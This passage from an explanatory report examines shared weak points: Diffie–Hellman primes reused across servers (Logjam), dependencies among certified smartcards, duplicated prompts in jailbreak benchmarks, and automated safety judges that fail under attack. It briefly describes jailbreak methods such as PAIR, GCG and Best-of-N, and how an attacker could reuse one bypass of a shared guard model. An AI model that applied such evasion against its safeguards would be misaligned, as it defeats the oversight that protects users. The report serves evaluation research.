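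These estimates are rough. In 2015 the team put S at 45 million core-years and the price of suitable hardware at hundreds of millions of dollars. Four years later they thought $13 million would buy enough special-purpose chips to process one prime a year. They warned that such estimates are often wrong by a factor of 10. Another team did the computation for a 768-bit prime in 2016, and the 2015 estimate for it turned out to be about seven times too high.

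### What the scans found

Adrian and colleagues scanned the internet in spring 2015 to see which primes servers used. They found that 8.4% of popular websites with encrypted connections (HTTPS) still accepted 512-bit primes, a leftover from 1990s US export rules. Of these sites, 92% used one of the same two primes. The more common one had been part of Apache, a widely used web server program, since 2005.

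Engineers had considered this leftover support harmless because modern browsers never requested a 512-bit prime. The team showed that an attacker between the browser and server could request one on the browser's behalf. The server signed the prime it sent, but the signature did not cover the type of key exchange, so the attacker could relabel the reply and the browser would accept it. Browser makers responded to the attack, which the team called Logjam, by rejecting short primes.

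The 1,024-bit primes were a larger problem, because servers chose them in ordinary connections and an attacker would only have to listen. The table shows the share of servers whose typical connections the attacker could read after building a database for one prime or for ten. SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote computers, and IKE is the protocol many VPNs use to agree on keys.

| Servers | One prime | Ten primes |
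|---|---|---|
| HTTPS, million most popular sites | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| VPN, IKE version 1 | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| VPN, IKE version 2 | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| SSH | 25.7% | 25.7% |

The VPN and SSH figures all depend on one prime, published in 1998, and the web figure depends on another. Two long computations would therefore have been enough for the whole middle column. Adrian and colleagues argued that leaked NSA documents about decrypting VPN traffic fit an attack of this kind, but acknowledged that the agency might have used another method.

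Other experts disputed how much traffic was exposed. Paul Wouters, who had 15 years of experience with IKE, criticised the VPN figures in *66% of VPN's are not in fact broken*, a post on nohats.ca in October 2015. A VPN server often cannot identify a customer at the start of a connection. It may accept a 1,024-bit prime at first because one old device needs it, then refuse that prime to everyone else once they identify themselves. The scanner had no login details, so it never reached the refusal and counted such servers as vulnerable.

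Wouters also objected that the scan left out servers that rejected all its offers, some of which were probably well configured. Only 44% of the servers that answered accepted any offer, and the 66% is a share of those. If none of the others used the prime, the true figure would be about 29%, even before correcting for the first problem. Wouters concluded that nobody could measure the share from outside. But he agreed that far too many VPN servers supported the old prime, and blamed administrators who were afraid to touch a working configuration.

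The cryptographers Eyal Ronen and Adi Shamir replied below the post that they had reached essentially the same conclusion about VPNs. They had also tested the web figures by connecting to each of the million most popular sites. About 18.7% of those that accepted HTTPS chose Diffie–Hellman with a prime of any length. The share was 4.5% among the top 1,000 sites and 2% among the top 100. Ronen and Shamir argued that intelligence services mostly want the traffic of large sites, such as email providers and social networks, so even an agency that had broken every prime could read only a few percent of the web connections it cared about. According to a leaked British document they cited, about 5% of the encrypted web traffic that the country's intelligence service observed used Diffie–Hellman.

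Ronen and Shamir's measurements are compatible with the original ones. Adrian and colleagues had noted that the most popular site using either of the two most common primes ranked only 31st in the world, and 18% of sites can easily account for a much smaller share of traffic. Ronen and Shamir connected with a 2013 version of the OpenSSL library, which may have led some servers to choose differently than they would with a current browser. Their web figures also do not apply to companies' VPNs. The damage depends on which servers share a prime as well as on how many do, because a spy may want one particular small site.

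### Sound primes, unsafe sharing

In the earlier cases, the component itself had a fault, but nobody has reported a hidden pattern or an unexplained origin for the common 1,024-bit primes. If only one server had used such a prime, an attacker would have needed millions of core-years of computation to read its traffic, which few would consider worthwhile. Millions of servers used the same prime, so the same computation became attractive. A laboratory that examined only one of these servers could have missed the problem even if it checked every number.

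Sharing a prime was dangerous only because 1,024 bits left so little margin. Adrian and colleagues saw "no disadvantage" in reusing primes that are strong enough, and estimated that the database for a 2,048-bit prime would take about a billion times as much work as for a 1,024-bit one. Even divided among a few million victims, that would be far too much work per victim.

For old systems that couldn't use longer primes, they suggested generating new 1,024-bit ones. This stops attackers from reusing their work on one shared prime against many systems, but someone could generate a prime with a secret weakness that is hard to detect. Operators also make mistakes, and the scans found 5,741 servers that had put one of Java's standard numbers in the wrong place. Software on the other end of a connection might not notice either problem. A later study examined more than 20 open-source libraries and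 applications. Until January 2016, none of them checked by default whether a received number belonged to the intended group, a check that blocks some attacks on certain types of prime.

The old prime has remained in use. *Diffie-Hellman Picture Show* (2024), a study of phone calls over Wi-Fi, found that 1,024-bit Diffie–Hellman was still the most common setting on many phones, including Apple's, and a frequent fallback when the phone company had not chosen a setting. Meanwhile, methods for factoring RSA keys, a related problem, have improved. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher factored an 896-bit number in September 2026 with the help of Claude and idle graphics processors. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys, which AI agents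 working with cryptographers found that November. These results do not automatically apply to Diffie–Hellman, which is several times harder to break at the same length, but they make 1,024 bits look even less safe than in 2015.

### References among certified products

A scan can identify a prime because servers send it openly. The parts inside a smartcard are harder to identify from outside, but its certification documents often name them. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) used these documents to map the links among all 5,394 products with Common Criteria certificates as of November 2023.

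Each certificate has an identifier. A program searched every product's certification report and security specification for the identifiers of other certificates and drew an arrow between the two products whenever it found one, producing 2,712 arrows. Some meant that the new product contained or shared a component with the old one, while others only pointed to an earlier version of the same product. To separate the two kinds, two researchers labelled 400 arrows by hand, agreeing on 94% of them. They then trained a classifier on half of these labels and tested it on the other half. Janovsky and colleagues put its error rate at roughly 10%.

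They define a certificate's reach as the number of products that use the certified product as a component, directly or indirectly. If a passport application runs on a card's operating system, and the operating system runs on a chip, the chip has a reach of 2 and the operating system a reach of 1. References to earlier versions do not count.

The highest reach was 77 certified products, for an Infineon chip with the library that caused ROCA, the flaw that made RSA primes predictable. Each of those products may exist in millions of copies. The ten certificates with the highest reach at the time of the study affected 23% of all valid smartcards, and the equivalent share had been above 10% since 2004. Outside smartcards and related devices, under 3% of products referred to another certificate for a component. These products may still share plenty of code that nobody certified, so the low figure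 doesn't show that they share less.

Products with higher reach also tended to have higher assurance levels. The rank correlation was 0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is weak but too strong to attribute to chance in a sample this large. Manufacturers have good reason to build on a highly certified chip, because they then have to prove only that they use it correctly and don't need to have it evaluated again. Smartcards also have unusually high assurance levels and many references, so the type of product may explain much of the correlation. Still, the most trusted chips tend to be the ones whose failure would affect the most products, and each new product built on one depends on that chip's evaluation having been sound.

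A reference does not always mean that a fault would spread. Janovsky and colleagues picked the certificate with the highest reach in each of 15 clusters of linked products and read the 245 references that led to them. In 69% of these, the newer product used the older one as a whole component. Even then, a card that contains the ROCA library but never generates RSA keys with it would be safe from that flaw. They left out the largest cluster, with 707 products, because it was too big to check by hand, and the share there could differ.

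### Citations of safety datasets

AI safety has no comparable map, and the nearest substitute is a count of citations. AdvBench (2023) is a set of 520 harmful requests, and HarmBench (2024) is a benchmark of similar requests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) used Google Scholar to count more than 5,700 papers that cite these two or their main derivatives, including StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench. They don't explain whether a paper that cites three of these sets counts once or three times.

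The citation count may overstate how much of the research literature a fault in AdvBench could affect. A paper can cite AdvBench as background, criticise it, or take a few prompts from it for an experiment that hardly matters to the conclusion. A paper depends on AdvBench the way a smartcard depends on its chip only if bad prompts would change its results.

Counts of actual use show much less concentration. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and checked which ones were included in nine popular benchmark suites. The suites used 26 of the datasets, and 17 of those appeared in only one suite. The most common was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, which appeared in four. Five others appeared in three suites each, and neither AdvBench nor HarmBench was among them.

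Röttger and colleagues also read the publications that accompanied 29 leading models, chosen from a ranking in July 2024. Sixteen of these reported some safety measurements. Developers used 14 open datasets in total, six of them only once. TruthfulQA was again the most common, with eight uses, and neither AdvBench nor HarmBench was in the top five. So in 2024, the attack datasets that researchers cite most were not the ones developers relied on most when releasing models. Safety testing has changed a lot since then, so a count of 2026 releases could look quite different.

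The low overlap suggests that a single bad dataset could not have spoiled most of the results, but the true overlap may be higher. Eleven of the 16 publications with safety results relied at least partly on private data, and outsiders cannot tell whether two private datasets contain the same prompts. Open datasets with different names can also overlap. Of the 59 that appeared in 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from older datasets, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. A developer who tests a model on two such datasets may be using some of the same prompts twice. Röttger and colleagues counted only datasets, so their figures don't show how many developers shared a judge or an evaluation harness.

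### What a map of safety claims would need

A useful map would start from individual claims, such as the 2% in the invented report. Arrows would lead from each claim to the prompt set, the judge, the harness and any guard model, and from each of these to whatever its makers built it from. The map should show, for example, that two judges were trained on the same human labels, or that half the questions in one prompt set came from another.

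Each part would need an identifier as precise as a certificate number. An evaluator who used only some of HarmBench's prompts would need to specify which ones, and one who used a judge would need to give its name, model version, instructions and the score that counts as harmful. Developers could give private test sets names and version numbers without publishing the contents. They would need some persuading, because an AI developer gains little from listing every borrowed part, whereas a smartcard maker saves money by referring to an existing certificate. A program that searched AI papers for names would therefore probably miss more links than Janovsky and colleagues did.

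The arrows would also need labels, so that the count includes tests that use a prompt set but excludes background citations. Training a model on a public prompt set would need its own label. Labels could also record whether the evaluator tested the borrowed part, and on which model, to separate checked assumptions from inherited ones.

The most direct way to measure a dependency is to replace the part and run the test again. If a different judge changes the 2% to 2.1%, the claim barely depends on the choice of judge, though this is reassuring only if the new judge doesn't share the original's weakness. If the figure rises to 8%, the claim depends heavily on that choice, and someone should check the answers on which the judges disagree.

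The map would also have to show how much each dependent matters, for the reason Ronen and Shamir gave. A fault in a judge that 500 student projects use may matter less than a fault in one that a single large developer uses to decide whether to release a model. Products that share a guard model deserve particular attention because, as with a shared prime, an attacker could reuse the same work against all of them. She might spend weeks finding a way past the guard model, then use it on every product with little extra effort. How well this works would depend on how much the products differ in other ways.

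### Three checks with one shared part

A map like this would also show whether several checks of the same model are really separate. Suppose that three laboratories test a model, and that each would miss a given fault 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Out of 1,000 such faults, only one would get past all of them. Now suppose the laboratories use different prompts but the same judge, and every miss happens because the judge does not recognise the harmful answer. Then all three miss the same faults, and 100 out of 1,000 get through. This is the worst case, because a fault that gets past all three must get past the first, which misses only 10%.

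Real checks probably lie somewhere in between, and even a small shared weakness can cause most of the faults that every laboratory misses. Suppose that a flaw in the judge causes all three laboratories to miss the same 10 of the 1,000 faults, and that each laboratory independently misses another 90, for a total of 100 each. The chance that all three miss any given one of the remaining 990 faults is (90/990)³, or about 0.08%, which adds less than one fault on average. About 11 faults now get past all three laboratories, roughly 11 times as many as with independent checks, although the judge caused only a tenth of each laboratory's misses.

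Adding a fourth laboratory with the same judge and the same miss rate would lower the number only from about 11 to 10. If the fourth laboratory missed faults just as often but independently of the others, the number would fall to about 1.

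## Reviews and audits of safety benchmarks

Laboratories that use separate judges can still miss the same faults if they share a benchmark that does not measure what it is named for. Researchers have looked for this problem by reading the papers that introduce benchmarks, comparing test items, and having AI models search individual tasks for mistakes.

### What benchmark papers define and justify

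For the review mentioned earlier, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, from which an AI model and human reviewers selected the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. The 29 experts answered the same 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what its developers wanted to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions they drew. GSM8K, for instance, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, its tasks are school-level word problems, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer.

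The table gives the shares that matter most for inherited assumptions.

| What the experts found | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of the measured property | 21.8% |
| Some items taken from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| All items taken from another benchmark | 7.7% |
| No uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 84.0% |
| No evidence that the benchmark is valid | 46.6% |

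Even when a benchmark defines the property it measures, other people may define that property differently. The experts considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, and Bean and colleagues give harmlessness as an example of a contested property. A model that declines to explain how locks work is harmless by one definition and needlessly unhelpful by another, so its score depends on which definition the benchmark's developers chose.

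A benchmark that reuses test questions is also shaped by the choices of whoever selected them. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a model's success on them does not predict how it would do with larger numbers. A benchmark built from AIME questions has the same limitation, even if its developers never considered the effect of the no-calculator rule.

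These percentages are approximate. A second expert reviewed a random 46 of the papers, and agreement between the two experts was 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also reports one figure inconsistently. Its results section says that 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from other benchmarks and 38.2% used human exams and other existing sources, but a later section gives 38.2% for benchmarks and exams together. Anyone citing the later section would therefore report a lower figure for the two combined than the results section gives for benchmarks alone.

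The review also covers little safety testing. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks dealt with alignment, and because the review covers conference papers, it leaves out tests that companies released without peer review. The experts judged what the papers reported, so a benchmark with no written definition might still work well, and one introduced in a carefully argued paper might be full of bad items.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Developers should define the property they want to measure, avoid measuring other things along with it, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for items leaking into training data, compare models statistically, study the models' errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. The advice on reuse would expose more inherited assumptions than the other recommendations. Developers who follow it would name the source of their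 items, examine its weaknesses, explain any changes, and report how the same models score on the old and new versions.

### Whether safety scores measure one thing

A review limited to safety benchmarks, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), found that 143 of the benchmarks it covered, or 68%, test a model with isolated messages. These tests leave out long conversations and the tasks with dozens of steps that many models now carry out.

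Whether a response is safe is also harder to judge than whether a sum is correct. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) cites a study of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which disclosed uncertainty about their item labels. Developers often dealt with this by removing borderline cases on which their human labellers disagreed. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the benchmark no longer tests borderline cases, where models may behave quite differently.

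Researchers can also check a benchmark by looking for patterns in its scores. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) proposes two such tests for HarmBench, the set of harmful requests introduced earlier. If a single tendency to decline harmful requests explains the results, one number per model should be enough to predict which items that model passes, and knowing which company built the model should not improve the prediction. If it does, the score may partly reflect which topics each company chose to train on.

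Safety benchmarks often give conflicting results for the same models. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites work by Gringras that found almost no generalisation from one safety benchmark to another. Most of the variation in scores came from particular pairings of model and benchmark, so a model could look safe on one test and unsafe on the next. This is not necessarily a fault, since a model may reliably refuse weapons requests and still repeat stereotypes, but it makes a good score on one benchmark weak evidence that a model is safe in general.

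The same paper cites Ren and colleagues, who found that many safety scores correlate strongly with general ability, so a rising score might show only that models have become more capable. The two findings are hard to reconcile, because benchmarks that all track ability should agree. The studies may have used different benchmarks, or one may have compared weak models with strong ones while the other compared models of similar ability.

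### Near-copies and alarming words

Golchin and Wetter examined the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. They used a small language model to turn each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity of every pair of lists, with identical requests scoring 1. They counted a request as unique if its similarity score with every other request in the set was below a chosen threshold.

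Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-identical to another request at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a random GSM8K sample of the same size. HarmBench had less duplication, with 16% of its requests closely matching another at 0.85, compared with 3.5% in a GSM8K sample of the same size.

AdvBench contains more different requests than the 57 (11%) counted as unique, because two requests that resemble each other both lose that label, although together they still amount to at least one. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, 207 remained. Their account of HarmBench is less clear. They write that it reaches 85% uniqueness at 0.9, yet they kept all 200 requests after removing duplicates at that threshold.

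GSM8K is also an imperfect comparison because its word problems involve different people, objects and numbers, while many harmful requests are short and begin the same way. Two requests for guides to different crimes may therefore get a high similarity score, even though a model might refuse one and answer the other. Golchin and Wetter chose a language model they expected to reduce this effect, but someone would have to read the groups to know how many repeat the same request.

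Other researchers have continued to assume that AdvBench is varied. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026), which appeared two months after Golchin and Wetter's paper, describes the set as "520 distinct harmful behaviors". It uses a sample of them to estimate which parts of a model matter most for safety, citing the set's "standardized and diverse distribution". The researchers inherited this assumption and could have checked it in an afternoon. Their results may still hold, but the sample probably covers fewer kinds of harm than its size suggests.

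*Chain of Risk* (2026) removed near-duplicates after pooling prompts from seven public sources. Training on one dataset and testing on another also requires checking for overlap between the two. For example, 25 of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT come directly from AdvBench.

Golchin and Wetter also criticize the wording of the requests. They listed the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and found many that make a bad purpose obvious, such as "steal" and "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers usually hide what they want. When they removed this wording and tested ten models on both versions of the requests, every model refused the reworded version far less often.

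If the two versions ask for the same thing, the original scores showed mainly that the models refuse requests that sound harmful. But removing words can change a request, and a model that answers a milder one may be behaving correctly. Golchin and Wetter tried to allow for this by instructing the judge to mark an answer as safer if the new version had lost the original aim. However, the judge was GPT-5.1, the same AI model that had rewritten the requests. Its safety verdicts matched the majority view of three experts on 90 of 100 answers, so ordinary judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

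The authors also work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that could benefit if AI developers decided they needed better safety data. This is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. It matters less for the duplicates, which anyone can count in the public files.

Openly worded requests are still useful because some people do ask for harmful help in plain words, and a model should refuse them. Researchers also use HarmBench's requests as starting points for attack methods that disguise them. But testing a model on the plain requests alone doesn't show that it would resist a careful attacker.

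### How repetition hides uncertainty

An invented example shows what duplicates do to a margin of error. Suppose that a set of 520 prompts contains only 60 distinct requests, 40 of them in nine wordings each and 20 in eight. A model complies with 52 of the prompts, or 10%. For a share p measured on n independent items, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If 52 of 520 answers are harmful (p = 0.1, n = 520), the margin is 2.6 percentage points, and the evaluator reports a range of 7.4% to 12.6%. But if the model treats every wording of a request alike, those 52 answers could come from six requests, four with nine wordings and two with eight. The evaluator then has only 60 independent observations, so the margin is 7.6 points and the range is 2.4% to 17.6%.

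Counting duplicates as independent items matters most when someone compares models. If one model complies with 10% of the prompts and another with 15%, the second looks less safe. With 520 independent items for each model, the margin of error on the difference is 4.0 points, so the 5-point gap looks real. With 60 items, the margin is 11.8 points, and the gap could easily be chance. Comparing the models request by request would narrow both margins, but the duplicates would still make the test look far more precise than it is.

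In practice, a model may refuse one wording and answer another. If each request has about m wordings and the results for two wordings of the same request have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent items is roughly

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is about 8.7. With ρ = 0.5, the 520 prompts give as much information as about 107 independent ones, and the margin of error around the 10% is 5.7 percentage points. For the real AdvBench, treating each of the 207 groups as a single item would make the margin about 1.6 times as wide as the usual formula gives.

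Repeated requests can also shift the score, because a request with nine wordings counts nine times. Researchers who test only 50 or 100 prompts from the set to save money may draw several versions of the same request without noticing.

### AI models as auditors

Checking tens of thousands of tasks by hand is slow and expensive. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) instead used Claude Opus 4.7 to check 168 benchmarks, some from the release reports of leading AI models and the rest from a 2025 conference. For each task, the model read the instructions, the reference answer and any grading code it could find, then reported problems and cited the files that showed them.

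Wang and colleagues told the model to imagine giving only the instructions to five experienced developers. A task was sound if most of them could reliably produce an answer that the grader would accept. An issue was major if no amount of expertise could make up for the missing or misleading information. The audit found major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks and minor ones in another 15.1%.

Safety and alignment had the highest rate of major issues of the nine fields, at 42.2% of tasks, compared with 13.2% in mathematics. About half of the issues in safety benchmarks concerned the grading. The 22 benchmarks in this group are varied and include neither AdvBench nor HarmBench. One of them, BenchmarkCards, is a set of descriptions of other benchmarks, and the auditor found major issues in 197 of the 200 entries it read. Among the actual tests, the rate ranged from 3% of the audited tasks in SAGE-Eval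 to 88% in SeCodePLT, so the average is a poor guide to any particular safety benchmark.

To measure the tool's precision, people reviewed 56 of the major issues it had reported in 12 prominent benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73%, or 91% if partly correct reports count. With only 56 reports, the 73% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Wang and colleagues give no separate figure for safety benchmarks, where it may be harder for a model to judge whether a grader is fair.

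They also checked how much the tool misses. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently fixed 21 problems in their tasks. When given records of models attempting those tasks, the tool found 14 of the 21, or 17 counting partial matches. The large survey did not use such records, so it probably missed more. The 25.7% therefore includes some false alarms and omits some real faults, and these errors may not cancel out.

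Another tool, BenchGuard, checks for contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment. Tu, Wang and colleagues (*Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, 2026) used it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that had already passed several rounds of human review, including checks by nine subject experts. They found 12 defects, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions asked for a list of drugs written as chemical structure codes, but the grader checked for the drugs' names, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

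Reviewers can easily miss a fault like this if they read the instructions and the grader separately, because each looks reasonable alone. Tu and colleagues also blame the way people write tasks, since someone who has just written a solution tends to forget which of its choices the instructions never mention.

BenchGuard itself found the 12 confirmed defects, so they do not show what share of all defects it finds. For a fairer test, Tu and colleagues used 50 biology tasks in which other experts had independently corrected 24 problems. Five AI models together matched 20 of these exactly, and the best single model matched 13. The whole audit cost less than $15.

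Its precision is harder to determine. On the tasks that experts had corrected, 38.7% of the best single model's reports exactly matched a correction. Tu and colleagues point out that this is not true precision, because a report without a match can still be right. For example, all five models flagged a reference solution that silently dropped two samples, which the experts had not recorded as a problem. But of the 272 unmatched reports the team sorted through, it considered only 24 to be strong candidates for real inconsistencies, and these fell into five groups. The tool is therefore good for finding possible problems, but someone still has to check its reports.

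Neither tool would have caught the problems in AdvBench. Both examine one task at a time, so they would not detect that hundreds of requests resemble each other. A request can also have clear wording and a fair grader yet be unlike anything a real attacker would write.

An audit may contain mistakes too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), which covers a check of five safety benchmarks including TruthfulQA, reports five kinds of fault in the researchers' own audit code. None was visible in the numbers the code produced. One case doesn't show how common such faults are, but it is a good reason to publish an audit's code along with its results.

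### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real faults in 12 open-source software projects. The model is given a description of the problem and the project's code, and its solution must pass hidden tests. OpenAI has used the benchmark to help judge whether its models can act autonomously, one of the risks it tracks. A test that rejects correct solutions is dangerous for that purpose because it makes a model look less capable than it is.

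OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described an unusually careful attempt to remove faulty tasks from a coding benchmark. The company worked with 93 software developers to examine 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one. It dropped every task in which any of the three found a serious fault, 68.3% of the total, and chose 500 of the rest. Other AI developers then reported their models' scores on this set, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

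In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and 59.4% of those tasks had serious flaws. One task's tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, which made many correct solutions fail. The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks, but even if the other 362 had no serious flaws, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, did.

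These flaws had been there since 2024. The first reviewers may have missed them partly because the best systems of the time failed most of the tasks, so a failure was no sign that something was wrong with the test. By 2026, a strong model failed only a few tasks, and those were obvious places to look. The flaws are hard to see without that clue. Wang and colleagues audited the same 500 tasks using only the task files and found major issues in just 21.

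The other problem, which grew worse over time, is that the tasks and their solutions are public, so models can be trained on them. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models had probably seen some of them in training. In 2026 it tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce some of the original solutions or details of the task descriptions. The benchmark kept the name "Verified", although the 2024 reviewers had checked whether the tasks were fair, which could not reveal how much future models would memorize.

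The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a commercial motive, since a leaked benchmark can make rival models look better. But OpenAI published examples of the flawed tasks that anyone can inspect, and it also reported the leak in its own model.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, also moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that developers were switching to it and that it gave a clearer signal of advanced ability. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro and retracted its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers put the number at 249.

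By then, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If at least 200 tasks were broken, no more than 73% were sound, so the top model must have passed some of the broken ones. This is possible because some tests are so weak that they accept incomplete solutions. Other tests reject correct solutions, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether it overstates or understates what the model can do.

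## Human checks of automated judges

Like the graders in coding benchmarks, the automated judges in safety tests can err in either direction. Researchers measure these errors by having people label the same answers.

### From one validation to many uses

HarmBench comes with its own judge, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that HarmBench's developers trained for the task. They validated it on 596 answers, each labeled by three people. When *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* repeated the comparison in 2026, the judge agreed with the human majority on 90% of the answers. It caught 97% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones.

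Researchers still use this judge. For example, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) runs it with its original instructions. The 596 answers came from many models and attacks, all from 2024 or earlier. Anyone who uses the judge on a 2026 model under a new attack assumes it is equally accurate there.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to doubt this. A new attack may make a model produce distorted text unlike anything in the validation set. A different model may phrase its answers differently. The requests may cover harms that are harder to recognise, such as subtle propaganda instead of explicit violence.

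The choice of judge matters even on the original 596 answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* also tested three small general-purpose models with a short grading instruction. People considered about 45% of the answers harmful. The figure was 53% according to HarmBench's judge, and 36%, 8% and 3% according to the three small models. The model with the 3% figure caught only 6% of the harmful answers, but its accuracy was 57% because it was right about nearly all the harmless ones. The study did not tune the instruction, so a better one might have helped.

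### Re-labelling 6,642 answers

Schwinn and colleagues tested five attacks on four open models, ranging in size from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen 3 32B, using 100 requests from HarmBench. The simplest repeats the request unchanged. PAIR uses a second model to reword it, and GCG adds a string of characters found by automated search. GCG-REINFORCE also uses a judge's scores to guide that search. Best-of-N makes small random changes to the letters and tries up to 10,000 times.

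An automated judge released with the StrongREJECT prompts screened the answers, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and paid for another 4,272 labels through Labelbox. Labels ran from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or higher counted as harmful.

By this standard, 1,437 of the 6,642 answers were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, so nearly four out of five of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were false alarms. The paper reverses the percentages, printing 78% harmful and 22% harmless. Its counts support 22% harmful, as does its remark that labels became rarer from 1 to 5. A reader who relied on the printed percentages would conclude that StrongREJECT was usually right.

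The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each pairing of model and attack. The judges were HarmBench's, JailJudge, and two guard models that researchers also use for judging, Aegis Guard and Llama Guard 3. Each had an overall accuracy between 50% and 60%, while guessing would be right half the time.

HarmBench's judge was right on only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the unchanged requests, compared with 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. A stricter or looser cut-off would not have helped much. JailJudge scored a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B higher than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

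### How far the result reaches

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that judges perform "close to random chance" in adversarial settings, but they tested the judges on a hard sample. The human labels didn't cover answers that StrongREJECT had judged safe, many of which were plain refusals that almost any judge would recognise. StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless answer in the sample as harmful, which makes similar judges more likely to misclassify them too.

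A judge can score well across all answers but poorly on those that aren't plain refusals. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 answers are plain refusals, and 220 of the other 1,000 are harmful. The judge recognises every refusal, catches 60% of the harmful answers, and wrongly flags half of the remaining 780 as harmful. It classifies 95% of the 10,000 answers correctly, but its labels give an attack success rate of 5.2%, when the true rate is 2.2%.

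Studies with broader samples have found much better agreement. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 answers. But it was wrong about one comparison group, where its labels gave a success rate of 32.3% and people found far less harm.

*SARSteer* (2025) reports a larger check, on 500 answers from five models that accept audio. Human labellers, who did not know which model or defence had produced each answer, agreed with the judge on 454. The judge flagged 43 answers that the labellers considered safe and missed three that they considered unsafe, so it rated 45% of the answers unsafe, compared with the labellers' 37%. It often flagged a safe answer because the answer discussed a dangerous topic.

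Judges can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed answers slightly without removing the harm, and the share of harmful answers that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cannot show how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody read the answers it judged harmless. If it missed a lot, the corrected figures understate how successful the attacks were.

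The human labels have limits too. Labellers decided whether the model had complied without checking whether its instructions would work, so they counted malicious code as harmful even if it would never run. The number of answers that would help a criminal is therefore probably below 1,437. They also counted partial compliance with many caveats as harmful, whereas HarmBench's judge is instructed to ignore vague or very short answers. Some of that judge's apparent misses may therefore reflect a stricter definition of harm. The stricter definition cannot explain its false alarms, which were answers that people considered harmless even by the looser standard.

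### What counts as a successful attack

Studies define a successful attack in very different ways. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists some papers that count an attack as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrase, others if it responds directly to the request, and others if it breaks a particular company's safety policy. *JailMeter* itself requires the model to understand the harmful request and answer it completely.

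To compare scoring methods, they ran 11 attacks on GPT-4o mini with 60 harmful questions and removed the answers that contained an explicit refusal. People labelled 330 of the remaining answers and judged 73 (22%) successful. The table gives the success rate that some existing methods would report for these answers, calculated from each method's error rates.

| Scoring method | Reported success rate | Accuracy |
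|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 0% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini with StrongREJECT's instructions | 8% | 81% |
| HarmBench's trained judge | 35% | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini scoring harm and compliance | 42% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini with instructions from the benchmark JailbreakRadar | 92% | 29% |

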